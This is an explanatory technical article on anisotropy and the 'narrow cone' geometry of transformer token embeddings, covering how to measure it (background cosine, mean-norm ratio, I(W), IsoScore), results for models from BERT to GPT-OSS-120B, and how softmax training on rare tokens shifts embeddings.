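# Anisotropy and the narrow-cone geometry of transformer token embeddings

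## What token embeddings are and where the idea of a narrow cone came from

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. For each token in a fixed vocabulary, the model stores a learned vector, a list of numbers called the token's embedding. In many models these vectors share a large common component, so even the embeddings of two unrelated tokens point in roughly the same direction from the origin. Researchers describe such embeddings as lying in a narrow cone. The general term for this uneven arrangement is anisotropy, while vectors that spread evenly over all directions around the origin are called isotropic.

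Anyone who compares embeddings by angle or maps them needs to know how much of the result comes from the common component and how much from the individual tokens.

### One token's path through a model

When a language model is given the text *The cat sat on the*, the tokenizer, a program separate from the network, replaces the token *cat* with its position in the vocabulary, say 8,000. The model then looks up row 8,000 of the input table, a large matrix whose rows are the vectors that enter the network, one for each token. *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) lists a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and vectors of 2,560 numbers for the model Pythia-2.8B, so the input table alone contains about 129 million numbers. The row for *cat* is the same in every text, because the lookup doesn't depend on the surrounding words.

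Each layer adds context by mixing the vector at one position with information from other positions (only earlier ones, in a model that writes from left to right). It outputs a new vector for that position, called a hidden state. The hidden state for *cat* after the tenth layer depends on the words before it, so it differs from one text to the next.

To predict the token after the final *the*, the model takes the last hidden state at that position and computes its dot product with each row of a second matrix, called the output table or unembedding. This gives one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function, described below, turns the scores into probabilities.

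Some models use a single matrix as both input table and output table, which is called weight tying. According to Razzhigaev and colleagues, the Bloom models tie their tables, while Pythia-2.8B and TinyLlama-1.1B use two separate ones. Bloom-560M has 250,680 tokens and vectors of 1,024 numbers, so its one table holds about 257 million numbers, nearly half of the 560 million parameters indicated by the model's name. An untied version would need another 257 million. With tying, each row must both represent a token's meaning at the input and distinguish that token from all the others at the output.

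### Angles, averages and four vectors

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (3,1) and (3,−1), it is 9 − 1 = 8. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, so both of these vectors have length √10, about 3.16. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths, here 8/10 = 0.8. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so (4,0) and (2,0) have a cosine similarity of 1 although one is twice as long as the other.

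The softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three scores multiplies every exponential by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change.

A toy table has four tokens: A = (3,1), B = (3,−1), C = (4,0) and D = (2,0). The mean vector, written μ, is the average of all the rows, here (3,0). Subtracting μ from every row is called centring, and each resulting vector is that token's residual. The residuals are (0,1), (0,−1), (1,0) and (−1,0).

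| Pair | Raw cosine | Cosine after centring | Distance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | −1 | 2.00 |
| C and D | 1.00 | −1 | 2.00 |
| A and C | 0.95 | 0 | 1.41 |
| A and D | 0.95 | 0 | 1.41 |
| B and C | 0.95 | 0 | 1.41 |
| B and D | 0.95 | 0 | 1.41 |

Before centring, all four vectors lie within about 18 degrees of the direction of μ, and the background cosine, the average over randomly chosen pairs of tokens, is 0.93. After centring, A and B point in opposite directions, and so do C and D. Centring doesn't move the tokens relative to one another, as the last column shows. C and D have a raw cosine of 1, but they are one of the two pairs furthest apart.

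"Narrow cone" describes how the vectors look from the origin, which is where cosine similarity measures the angles between them. Even a perfectly round cloud of points looks like a narrow cone if the origin is far enough outside it. High cosines alone therefore don't establish that the vectors are crowded together.

The residuals happen to be isotropic, as far as four vectors in a plane can be. Their average cosine is −1/3 rather than 0 because there are only four of them. For n vectors of equal length that add up to zero, the average cosine over pairs is −1/(n − 1), which is nearly 0 for a vocabulary of 50,000. A zero mean does not guarantee isotropy, though. For example, the vectors (2,0), (1,0), (−1,0) and (−2,0) average to zero but all lie on one line.

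If the same toy table is used as an output table and the final hidden state is (1,2), the scores for A, B, C and D are 5, 1, 4 and 2, and the softmax gives 0.70, 0.01, 0.26 and 0.03. Centring the table lowers every score by 3, to 2, −2, 1 and −1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. For a given hidden state, an output table with a background cosine of 0.93 can therefore give the same predictions as one with a background cosine of −0.33. Subtracting μ from an input table, however, changes what the first layer receives. The same is true of a tied table, because it is used for both input and output.

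### From word2vec to transformers

Word vectors already had a common component before the transformer was introduced. In the 2010s the standard way to get them was word2vec or GloVe, which learn one vector per word from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017), first posted in February 2017, examined several published and self-trained sets of these vectors and found that none of them averaged to zero. The length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the vectors, later called the mean-norm ratio in this report, was between about 1/6 and 1/2. The nonzero mean contradicted a theory of word vectors that Arora and colleagues had published the year before, which assumed that the vectors were isotropic. Subtracting the mean did not make them isotropic, because much of what was left lay in roughly 8 dimensions out of 300. Mu and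 Viswanath proposed a correction that removes both the mean and the few dominant directions.

The cone itself appeared in September of that year in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling* (Mimno and Thompson, 2017), which studied one variant of word2vec. Skip-gram learns two vectors for every word, a word vector and a context vector. For each pair of words that occur near each other, the algorithm moves the word vector towards the neighbour's context vector and away from the context vectors of a few randomly drawn words, called "negative samples". Mimno and Thompson trained 50-dimensional vectors for about 70,000 words of Wikipedia text and examined 400 of them, 100 from each of four frequency bands. All 400 word vectors had a large positive dot product with the mean, so they pointed in roughly the same direction, while the context vectors pointed in roughly the opposite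 direction.

They also varied the number of negative samples from 1 to 15, with ten training runs for each setting. The average dot product with the mean vector rose with the number of negative samples, whatever the random starting point. This is good evidence that the cone came from the training procedure rather than from the language itself. GloVe vectors trained on the same text formed no such cone.

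Gao, He and colleagues (2019) introduced the narrow cone to the literature on transformers in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. They trained a standard transformer to translate between English and German, using the same embedding table for input and output, and projected the embeddings to two dimensions. The embeddings clustered on one side of the origin, and almost every pair had a positive cosine similarity. For comparison, they plotted word2vec vectors and the output weights of a small network that classifies handwritten digits, both of which surrounded the origin. They called the transformer's pattern the representation degeneration problem, attributed it to training pushing rare words away from most hidden states, and argued that it limits what the model can express.

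The contrast with word2vec is less sharp than the plots suggest, since Mimno and Thompson had found a narrow cone in word2vec vectors two years earlier. How strong the cone is seems to depend a good deal on the variant of word2vec. From Mu and Viswanath's figures for two versions trained on the same Wikipedia text, the mean-norm ratio works out to 0.54 for skip-gram and 0.25 for CBOW, which predicts a word from its neighbours. Their GloVe vectors, trained on a far larger corpus than Mimno and Thompson used, have a ratio of 0.38, so GloVe has a common component too. It is safer to say that older methods produced anything from a mild shift to a clear cone.

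A component shared by the embeddings can make the cosine between nearly all pairs positive, but this isn't necessarily harmful. The toy table above has a shared component and lost no predictive power from it. Raw cosines can't show whether the embeddings are also poorly separated from each other.

### Hidden states under the name of embeddings

Later in 2019, Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* reported a cone in hidden states rather than token embeddings. Ethayarajh fed sentences to three language models, the transformers BERT and GPT-2 and the older recurrent network ELMo, recorded the hidden states after every layer, and averaged the cosine between randomly sampled occurrences of words. In GPT-2 the average was roughly 0.6 from the second layer to the eighth, then climbed steeply to almost 1 in the last layer, which is probably the most striking result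 in the subject.

Ethayarajh treated the input separately as "layer 0", a baseline without context, and found that nearly all the hidden layers were more anisotropic. His layer 0 still differs slightly from the input table, because GPT-2 adds a vector for the token's position before the first layer. He also sampled occurrences of words in running text, so common words counted many times, and he left out words that appeared in fewer than five contexts. An average over the rows of the table counts each token once, including the thousands of rare tokens on which Gao and colleagues base their explanation.

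Many later papers call hidden states "embeddings" or "token embeddings." For example, *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines embedding condensation as a state in which the cosines between "token embeddings" concentrate near 1, and refers to a narrow cone. These embeddings are the contextualized vectors after a given layer, so the paper's measurements don't concern the input table. It measures cosines between pairs of positions within one passage, averaged over 100 passages, and finds values close to 1 in the deeper layers of the smallest GPT-2, with much less of this in the largest. The paper also uses "token embedding layer" to mean the input table, when it describes a comparison method that resets that layer during training.

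Confusing the two kinds of vectors leads to mistakes about causes. In checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, Liu and colleagues found that condensation was strongest before any training and weakened as training went on. Gao and colleagues argue that training creates the cone in the embedding table. The papers describe different vectors, but a reader who takes both to be about token embeddings will think one of them must be wrong.

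"Anisotropy" also has more than one meaning. Razzhigaev and colleagues, who also call the vectors at each layer "embeddings", centre them first and then measure what share of the remaining variation lies along a single direction. On that measure the four toy vectors score 0.5, the lowest value possible in two dimensions, while their raw background cosine is 0.93. In *Improving Neural Language Generation with Spectrum Control*, Huang, Huang and colleagues apply the name "representation degeneration problem" to contextualized embeddings at the output layer, although their proposed remedy acts on the output table. Readers can usually tell which object a paper is about by checking whether the measurement required choosing a layer and some input text, since hidden states require both and an embedding table requires neither.

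A cosine of 0.99 between hidden states is no evidence about the input table, because a layer can change the angles between vectors. Suppose the table consists of the four centred vectors, with A and B exactly opposed, and the first layer only adds the fixed vector (100,0) to each input. A and B leave that layer as (100,1) and (100,−1), with a cosine of 0.9998. A layer that subtracted (3,0) from each vector in the original table would instead turn a narrow cone into an even spread. Ethayarajh's paper mentions 0.99 as a hypothetical average cosine between two random words, to show that a cosine of 0.95 between two uses of the same word would then be a sign of difference.

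## Measuring whether an embedding table forms a cone

Anyone who can download a model's weights can measure its embedding table without running the model. The procedure is to choose a table, decide how to count the tokens, compute one or more measures of unevenness, then subtract the mean vector and compute them again. Comparing the two sets of results separates the effect of the mean from any stretching of the cloud of vectors around it.

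### Choosing the table and the tokens

A model with untied weights has separate input and output embedding tables. They can give opposite results, so a published value means little without the name of the table it describes. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, measured both tables of Pythia, a family of language models that EleutherAI trained at sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In the 70-million-parameter model, the input table was nearly isotropic and the output table was almost completely anisotropic.

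The result also depends on whether each row counts once or in proportion to its token's frequency, because some tokens are far more common than others. In a corpus of CNN news split with BERT's tokenizer, 13 tokens make up over 30% of the text and 85 make up half of it, while covering 98% takes nearly 15,000. A frequency-weighted average therefore describes the vectors that usually enter the network rather than the table as a whole.

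The same embedding table can give quite different average cosines for different samples of text. Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, sampled pairs of tokens from sentences in 30 languages and computed each language's average cosine at every layer of nine Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. At the input embeddings, where all 30 languages share one table, languages with less text on the web tended to have higher average cosines in all nine models, with rank correlations between −0.24 and −0.56. Repetition may explain some of this. If a tokenizer splits a language into a small set of short fragments, a random pair is more likely to contain the same token twice, and the cosine of a vector with itself is 1.

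An embedding table may contain rows for tokens that never appeared in training. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, measured the length of every row in an embedding table of gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. About 936 rows had a length of about 2, mostly for reserved tokens and stray bytes, and Finke infers that these tokens did not occur in the training text. These rows make up less than half a percent of the vocabulary, so they hardly affect an average over all rows, but they could easily mislead someone who plots a few hand-picked tokens.

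The values below count every row once, except where the text says otherwise.

### Background cosine and mean-norm ratio

Computed over all pairs of different tokens, the background cosine of a 50,257-token vocabulary is an average of about 1.26 billion values, which is why many papers sample instead. Meyer and Buys used 1,000 pairs per layer, for example. Machina and Mercer rearranged the average so that no sampling is necessary:

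1. Divide each row by its length, which gives a unit vector.
2. Add up all n unit vectors.
3. Take the dot product of this sum with itself, and call the result S.
4. The background cosine is (S − n)/(n² − n).

This works because S includes the cosine of every token with every other token, counted in both orders, plus the cosine of each token with itself. The n self-cosines are all 1, so subtracting n removes them. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens rather than its square. For very large sets, Machina and Mercer add the vectors in blocks of a million and then combine the blocks in pairs, which limits rounding errors.

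In the toy table from the previous section, with A = (3,1), B = (3,−1), C = (4,0) and D = (2,0), the unit vectors add up to (3.90,0), so S is 15.19. The background cosine is (15.19 − 4)/12, or 0.93, the same as the average over the six pairs listed there. Multiplying each unit vector by its token's share of the text before adding weights the average by frequency. The dot product of the weighted sum with itself is the average cosine of two tokens drawn independently from the text, including draws that pick the same token twice.

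The mean-norm ratio is the length of μ divided by the average row length. It is 0 when the rows sum to zero and 1 when they all point the same way. For the toy table it is 3/3.08, or 0.97.

If ū is the average of the unit vectors, their sum is nū, so S = n²|ū|² and the background cosine is (n|ū|² − 1)/(n − 1). With tens of thousands of tokens, this is almost exactly |ū|². If every row has the same length r, dividing the rows by r also divides their mean by r, so |ū| = |μ|/r, which is the mean-norm ratio. The background cosine is then almost exactly the square of the mean-norm ratio.

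When row lengths vary, the relation is only approximate, because long rows have more weight in μ than in ū. The error is small unless length is correlated with direction, as when the longest rows lie closest to the common direction.

In RoBERTa-large, a BERT-type model trained for longer and on more text, the mean vector has length 2.53 and the rows have an average length of 4.36. The ratio is 0.58, and its square predicts a background cosine of 0.34. The measured value is 0.33. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) reports both measures for the hidden states of three code models, averaged over each code sample, and these results also fit the prediction. In CodeLlama, the mean-norm ratio ranges from 0.85 to 0.99 across the layers, which predicts background cosines from 0.72 to 0.98. The measured range is 0.74 to 0.97.

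The square root of the background cosine equals the average cosine between a row and the common direction ū. For RoBERTa-large it is about 0.57, which corresponds to an angle of 55 degrees. That is wide for a cone described as "narrow", although in 1,024 dimensions unrelated random vectors would lie very close to 90 degrees from any given direction. A background cosine of 0.98, the highest that Diera and colleagues found for hidden states, corresponds to 8 degrees.

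### I(W) and IsoScore

Papers on embedding tables often report partition-function isotropy, I(W), which Mu and Viswanath introduced in the paper on word vectors described earlier. For a direction c of length 1, take the dot product of c with every row, raise e to each of these numbers, and add up the results. The total is Z(c), the partition function. If the vectors spread evenly around the origin, Z(c) should be about the same in every direction, so

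I(W) = (smallest Z(c)) / (largest Z(c)),

which is 1 for an isotropic table and close to 0 for a very anisotropic one. Nobody can check every direction, so in practice c runs through the eigenvectors of WᵀW, a matrix computed from the table W. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how far the rows extend along them from the origin.

For the toy table, the eigenvectors are (1,0) and (0,1). Z is 102.2 along the first and 5.09 along the second, so I(W) is 0.05. After centring, Z is 5.09 along both, so I(W) is 1.

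I(W) depends mostly on the length of the mean vector μ. Each row is μ plus a residual, so Z(c) is e^(c·μ) times the partition function of the residuals alone. If the residuals form a round cloud, that second factor hardly depends on c. When μ is large, one eigenvector lies almost along it (in RoBERTa-large the cosine between the two is 0.99) and the others are nearly perpendicular to it. I(W) is therefore close to e^(−|μ|). In the toy table, μ has length 3, and e^(−3) is about 0.05, which matches the value found above.

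Before centring, I(W) depends on the absolute length of the mean rather than its length relative to the rows. Dividing every number in the toy table by 10 changes no angle and leaves the background cosine at 0.93, but I(W) rises from 0.05 to 0.74. This makes it hard to use I(W) to compare models whose rows differ in length.

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) also found in *IsoScore* that the usual approximation of I(W) can change when the cloud is rotated. Rotating a two-dimensional cloud by 120 degrees raised its score from 0.45 to 0.67, although the eigenvectors should rotate with the cloud and leave the score unchanged. Anyone who writes their own code for I(W) should test it on a rotated copy of the table.

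IsoScore, their alternative, is based only on variance. It starts from the principal components of the table, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the centred vectors vary along them. If the variances along the d components are v₁ to v_d, Rudman and colleagues scale this list to length √d, measure its distance from a list of d ones, and convert the distance into a score between 0 and 1. Their formula simplifies to

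IsoScore = ((v₁ + … + v_d)² / (v₁² + … + v_d²) − 1) / (d − 1).

If the variance is equal along k of the d components and zero along the rest, the fraction inside the brackets is k, and the score is (k − 1)/(d − 1). A cloud that has equal variance in five of nine dimensions and none in the rest scores 0.5, and one that lies on a line scores 0. The toy table has equal variance in both dimensions, so it scores 1 before and after centring.

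| Measure | Toy table | After centring | Depends on the mean | Depends on overall scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background cosine | 0.93 | −0.33 | yes | no |
| Mean-norm ratio | 0.97 | 0 | yes | no |
| I(W) | 0.05 | 1 | yes | yes |
| IsoScore | 1 | 1 | no | no |

"Overall scale" means multiplying every row by the same number. Rudman and colleagues list average cosine among the measures that fail their scale test, but rescaling a whole table cannot change any cosine. Enlarging only the residuals while keeping the mean fixed would change the cosines.

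Rudman and colleagues define isotropy as equal variance in all directions, so the mean is irrelevant. They conclude that average cosine and I(W) do not measure isotropy. To demonstrate this, they drew points from an isotropic ten-dimensional distribution and moved its mean steadily farther from the origin. With a mean of 20 and a variance of 1 in every coordinate, the average cosine works out to about 0.998, while the IsoScore stays near 1.

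Their criticism is sound if the goal is to measure whether the vectors use all the available dimensions. But whether a table forms a cone depends on the vectors' directions from the origin, and IsoScore can't detect this because it gives a round cloud the same score wherever the cloud lies. The background cosine or the mean-norm ratio detects the cone, and IsoScore describes the cloud that remains after the mean is subtracted.

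### A cloud away from the origin

Displacement changes a table's singular values as well as its angles, so a displaced cloud can resemble a degenerate one. The singular values measure how far the points extend from the origin along each main direction. For points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, centred on the origin, the three singular values are equal. If the whole sphere moves 3 units away, one singular value becomes about 5.3 times as large as the other two, although the sphere keeps its shape.

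Gao and colleagues pointed to rapidly falling singular values as a sign that embeddings degenerate. A large gap after the first singular value is not enough to establish this, because displacing a sphere from the origin is alone enough to produce one. But displacement cannot explain a steady decline among the remaining values.

Centring a real embedding table shows how much of its cone is due to displacement. The values below for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 date from 2021. Machina and Mercer plot values like these next to their own. The last column, added here, is the estimate e^(−|μ|).

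| Model | Length of mean | Mean-norm ratio | I(W) | I(W) after centring | e^(−length of mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base-uncased | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| BERT-base-cased | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| BERT-large-uncased | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| BERT-large-cased | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
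| RoBERTa-large | 2.53 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 2.05 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, 24 layers | 2.04 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.13 |

Subtracting the mean embedding from every row raises the score of the smaller GPT-2 from 0.12 to 0.91 and the scores of all four BERT models to 0.96 or higher. This suggests that most of these tables are nearly round clouds that have drifted away from the origin in a common direction because of how softmax training moves rare tokens, and that the cone is mostly an effect of where the origin lies. A thin bundle would stay just as thin after the mean was removed. RoBERTa-large is the exception to this pattern, reaching only 0.64.

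The estimate in the last column is close to the measured I(W) for seven of the eight models, which confirms that the uncentred score mainly reflects the absolute length of the mean vector. The score is therefore a poor guide to how narrow a cone is. BERT-base-uncased has a narrower cone than the smaller GPT-2, with a mean-norm ratio of 0.67 against 0.52, but I(W) makes GPT-2 look far more anisotropic because GPT-2's mean vector is more than twice as long.

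For the larger GPT-2, a mean vector of length 2.04 should give an I(W) of about 0.13, not 0.52. The centred score is 0.95, so the shape of the embedding cloud is unlikely to explain the difference. Either the mean length or the I(W) of 0.52 is probably wrong.

The evidence that these clouds are displaced from the origin is stronger than the evidence that they are round. Rudman and colleagues object that I(W) is close to 1 for centred data generally, so a high score after centring proves little. The previous section's four vectors on a line, (2,0), (1,0), (−1,0) and (−2,0), support this objection. They have a zero mean, an IsoScore of 0 and an I(W) of 0.38. Shrinking them to a tenth of their length raises I(W) to 0.99, although they still lie on a line. Any centred table will have an I(W) close to 1 if its vectors are short enough.

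A low score after centring is more informative than a high one. RoBERTa-large's 0.64 must come from the residuals, and removing the 11 largest of its 1,024 principal components raises the score to 0.956, so its cloud is noticeably stretched along a few directions as well as displaced from the origin. For the other models, an IsoScore of the embedding table would be a better test. Rudman and colleagues published IsoScores below 0.18 for GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, but they measured hidden states, not embedding tables. Those scores show that the hidden states vary mainly along a few directions.

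### Pythia and Falcon

Machina and Mercer measured I(W) before and after centring to test whether newer models also have what they call "a translated isotropic ball". In Pythia, the input tables were nearly isotropic at every size. The output tables of the 70-million and 160-million-parameter models were strongly anisotropic, and centring made them much more isotropic. From 410 million parameters upwards, the output tables scored between 0.73 and 0.82 before centring and almost 1 afterwards.

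Machina and Mercer give 0.52 as the highest earlier value for a transformer. This overlooks BERT-base-cased, at 0.59, but the larger Pythia models clearly exceed both values. These models are good counterexamples to the common belief that training a transformer always produces a strongly anisotropic table. Machina and Mercer suggest that Pythia's high values may be partly due to its separate input and output tables.

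The width of the cones is less clear because the scores depend on scale. By the estimate above, scores of 0.73 to 0.82 correspond to mean vectors about 0.3 to 0.2 long. Such a mean is negligible if the rows have a length of 2, but it produces a distinct cone if they have a length of 0.4. Machina and Mercer computed average cosines for Pythia, but over the tokens of running text rather than the rows of the tables. Computing the background cosine of the tables would show how wide the cones are.

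They also followed the output tables of three Pythia models through 21 stages of training. Each table starts out isotropic because it is initialized with random vectors. In the models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, I(W) then dropped sharply before slowly recovering. About a third of the way through training, the 70-million model's score began to fall again, and it ended near zero. The 6.9-billion model's score declined gradually and settled at around 0.77. Centring the tables restored nearly perfect scores at every stage. A cone can evidently weaken as well as strengthen during training, so a measurement at one stage doesn't show which is happening.

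Machina and Mercer also measured the output tables of three other models. GPT-NeoX-20B, whose architecture and training resemble Pythia's, had the next best scores but was clearly less isotropic than the large Pythia models. Falcon-7B was the only model whose score hardly changed after centring. Centring removes the mean's contribution, so the unevenness of Falcon's table must lie in the residuals. A two-dimensional projection of the table had an odd structure, which centring also left unchanged. A displaced round cloud describes many tables well, but not Falcon's, so it isn't safe to assume that a new model's table has this shape.

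### Newer models and the case of GPT-OSS-120B

*Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, May 2026) reports raw background cosines for the input tables of six recent models, ranging from 135 million to 671 billion parameters. The paper's main subject is a replacement for learned input tables, and the measurements serve as a diagnostic. It also reports the length of each table's mean vector. Dividing that length by the square root of the background cosine gives a rough average row length, shown in the last column below.

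| Model | Tables | Background cosine | Length of mean | Implied row length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | tied | 0.45 | 2.18 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | tied | 0.13 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | tied | 0.06 | 0.26 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | untied (see below) | 0.05 | 21.99 | 98 |
| Qwen3-32B | untied | 0.02 | 0.19 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | untied | 0.01 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

Of the six modern input tables, only SmolLM2-135M's forms a narrow cone comparable to those of the older models. Its rows lie on average 48 degrees from the common direction. The average angle is about 69 degrees in Llama-3.2-1B and at least 76 degrees in the other four.

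Shravan attributes SmolLM2's high value to its small size and limited training, which would have left its tokens not fully differentiated. This explanation is doubtful because an embedding table starts as random vectors with a background cosine near 0, so too little training would leave the value low. Shravan also lists 2 trillion training tokens for both SmolLM2-135M and Gemma-3-1B, but Gemma's background cosine is only 0.06.

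A long mean vector indicates a strong common component only if the rows of the embedding table are not much longer than it is, so comparing mean vector lengths alone can mislead. Shravan reports that GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, has about 60 times more anisotropy than the next most anisotropic model, Llama-3.2-1B, leaving SmolLM2 aside. That figure is the ratio of the two models' mean vector lengths, 21.99 and 0.35, and doesn't account for the lengths of their rows.

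The embedding rows of GPT-OSS-120B are much longer than their mean. The background cosine is 0.05, and its square root is 0.22, so the mean is about 22% as long as the average row. This puts the average row's length at roughly 98, or between 94 and 104 allowing for the rounding of 0.05. By background cosine, GPT-OSS-120B is less anisotropic than Llama-3.2-1B, whose value of 0.13 is more than twice as high. GPT-OSS-120B's mean is large because the whole table has a large scale.

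Finke's measurements of row lengths support this. The 16 longest rows for English tokens in the gpt-oss table have lengths between about 212 and 247, with *accordingly* and *code* the longest. Finke thinks, but is not certain, that the table came from the 120-billion model. The row lengths range from 2 to almost 250, so they are not "similar" and the figure of 98 is an estimate, but it is clearly of the right order. If the rows had lengths close to 22, the background cosine would have to be near 1.

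Shravan discusses the contrast between the large mean and the small cosine, but describes the cosine as low alignment "after centering". It must be the raw value, as labelled in the results heading, because centring would also have brought SmolLM2's 0.45 close to zero. Using I(W) would repeat the mistake about scale in a more extreme form. For a mean of length 22, the estimate e^(−|μ|) is less than one in a billion, which would make GPT-OSS-120B look almost perfectly anisotropic.

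The overall scale of an input table also has a limited effect on the network. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), both models normalize each vector before every attention and feed-forward block by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries. Multiplying all rows by 50 therefore gives the first attention block essentially the same input, but it makes the embedding larger relative to what the later layers add to it.

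The model card also shows that Shravan is wrong to list GPT-OSS-120B as tied and to suggest that tying partly explains its long mean vector. OpenAI gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, vectors of 2,880 numbers, and 1.16 billion parameters for the embedding and unembedding together. One table contains 201,088 × 2,880 numbers, or about 0.58 billion, so 1.16 billion parameters make two separate tables. The model is therefore untied, and tying cannot explain its long mean vector. The same calculation can show whether any other model is tied if its developer publishes the vocabulary size, the vector length and the number of embedding parameters.

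With this correction, the three tied models in Shravan's set have the highest background cosines and the three untied models have the lowest. But the tied Gemma-3-1B and the untied GPT-OSS-120B differ by only 0.01, and the tied models are also the three smallest, so the effect of tying cannot be separated from that of size using these six measurements.

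## How softmax training and rare tokens push embeddings together

An embedding table starts out as random vectors scattered around the origin, so if the vectors later sit to one side, training must have moved them there. The usual explanation is the loss function. At every position in the training text, the model scores all the tokens in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the output table to raise the score of the token that came next and lower the others. A rare token is almost never the one that came next, so nearly every adjustment moves its vector away from some hidden state. If the hidden states have a direction in common, the vectors for rare tokens drift together in the opposite direction.

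### The gradient for one token's vector

Let h be the final hidden state at one position, w_i the output vector of token i, and y the token that comes next in the text. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the softmax gives token i the probability

p_i = e^(h·w_i) / (e^(h·w_1) + … + e^(h·w_V)).

The loss at this position is −log p_y, which is 0 when the correct token has a probability of 1 and grows as that probability falls. Written out in full,

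loss = −h·w_y + log(e^(h·w_1) + … + e^(h·w_V)).

The gradient for w_i is the direction in which moving w_i raises the loss fastest. The logarithm contributes p_i h for every token, because the derivative of the log of a sum with respect to one score is that token's share of the sum. The first term contributes −h, but only for the correct token. The gradient is therefore

- (p_y − 1)h for the correct token, and
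- p_i h for every other token.

Plain gradient descent updates each vector by subtracting its gradient times a small learning rate. This moves the correct token's vector in the direction of h by an amount proportional to 1 − p_y, and every other token's vector in the opposite direction by an amount proportional to that token's probability.

In the toy table from the first section, the hidden state (1,2) gave A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.70, 0.01, 0.26 and 0.03. Suppose C is the correct token and the learning rate is 0.1.

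| Token | Probability | Gradient | Change in the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70h | (−0.070, −0.139) |
| B | 0.01 | 0.01h | (−0.001, −0.003) |
| C (correct) | 0.26 | −0.74h | (0.074, 0.149) |
| D | 0.03 | 0.03h | (−0.003, −0.007) |

A is pushed hardest because it had the highest probability, while B and D barely move. In a vocabulary of 50,000, most tokens have a probability far below 0.01 at most positions, so a single push on a rare token is tiny. These pushes matter only because they are numerous and few pulls offset them.

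### Where a token that never occurs would end up

Gao and colleagues start with the extreme case of a token that is in the vocabulary but never in the training text. They hold the hidden states and all other vectors fixed and ask which position for this token's vector w would minimize the loss. At the hidden state h_i, w affects the loss only through

log(e^(h_i·w) + C_i),

where C_i is the sum of the exponentials for the other tokens. This falls as the dot product h_i·w falls, and it approaches log C_i without ever reaching it. The ideal w would therefore have a hugely negative dot product with every hidden state at once.

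Suppose some direction v has a negative dot product with all the hidden states, which Gao and colleagues call a "uniformly negative direction". Moving w farther along v then always lowers the loss at every position, so no finite w minimizes the loss.

Gao and colleagues prove that a direction v whose dot product with every hidden state is negative exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states does not contain the origin. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the hidden states. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. If the origin were a weighted average of the hidden states, the same weighted average of their dot products with v would be 0, which is impossible when all of them are negative. If the origin lies outside the hull, some plane through the origin has the whole hull on one side, and v can point perpendicular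 to that plane, away from the hull.

For the hidden states (1,2) and (2,−1), the direction (−1,0) has negative dot products with both, −1 and −2. Adding a third hidden state at (−3,0) forms a triangle that contains the origin. Every direction now has a positive dot product with at least one of the three, so moving a vector too far in any direction raises the loss, and the loss is lowest at a finite position.

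A real model produces billions of varied hidden states, and one might expect them to surround the origin. Gao and colleagues argue that layer normalization, which many transformers apply just before the output table, prevents this. It subtracts the average entry from every entry of the vector and divides by the standard deviation of the entries. It then multiplies entry k by a learned scale g_k and adds a learned bias b_k. After the subtraction the entries always add up to zero, so every hidden state h that comes out satisfies

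h_1/g_1 + … + h_d/g_d = b_1/g_1 + … + b_d/g_d.

The right-hand side is the same number for every text, and nothing in training pushes it to exactly 0. If it isn't 0, all the hidden states lie in a plane that misses the origin, and either the vector with entries 1/g_k or its opposite is a uniformly negative direction.

A two-dimensional example shows how weak this effect can be. With only two entries, the normalized vector must be (1,−1) or (−1,1). If g = (1,2) and b = (0.5,0), the hidden states are (1.5,−2) and (−0.5,2), and the direction (−1,−0.5) has a dot product of −0.5 with both. But it makes angles of only about 100 and 103 degrees with them, and a smaller bias would bring the angles closer to 90. The theorem's condition holds for almost any bias, so meeting it doesn't show whether a model has a strong cone or hardly any.

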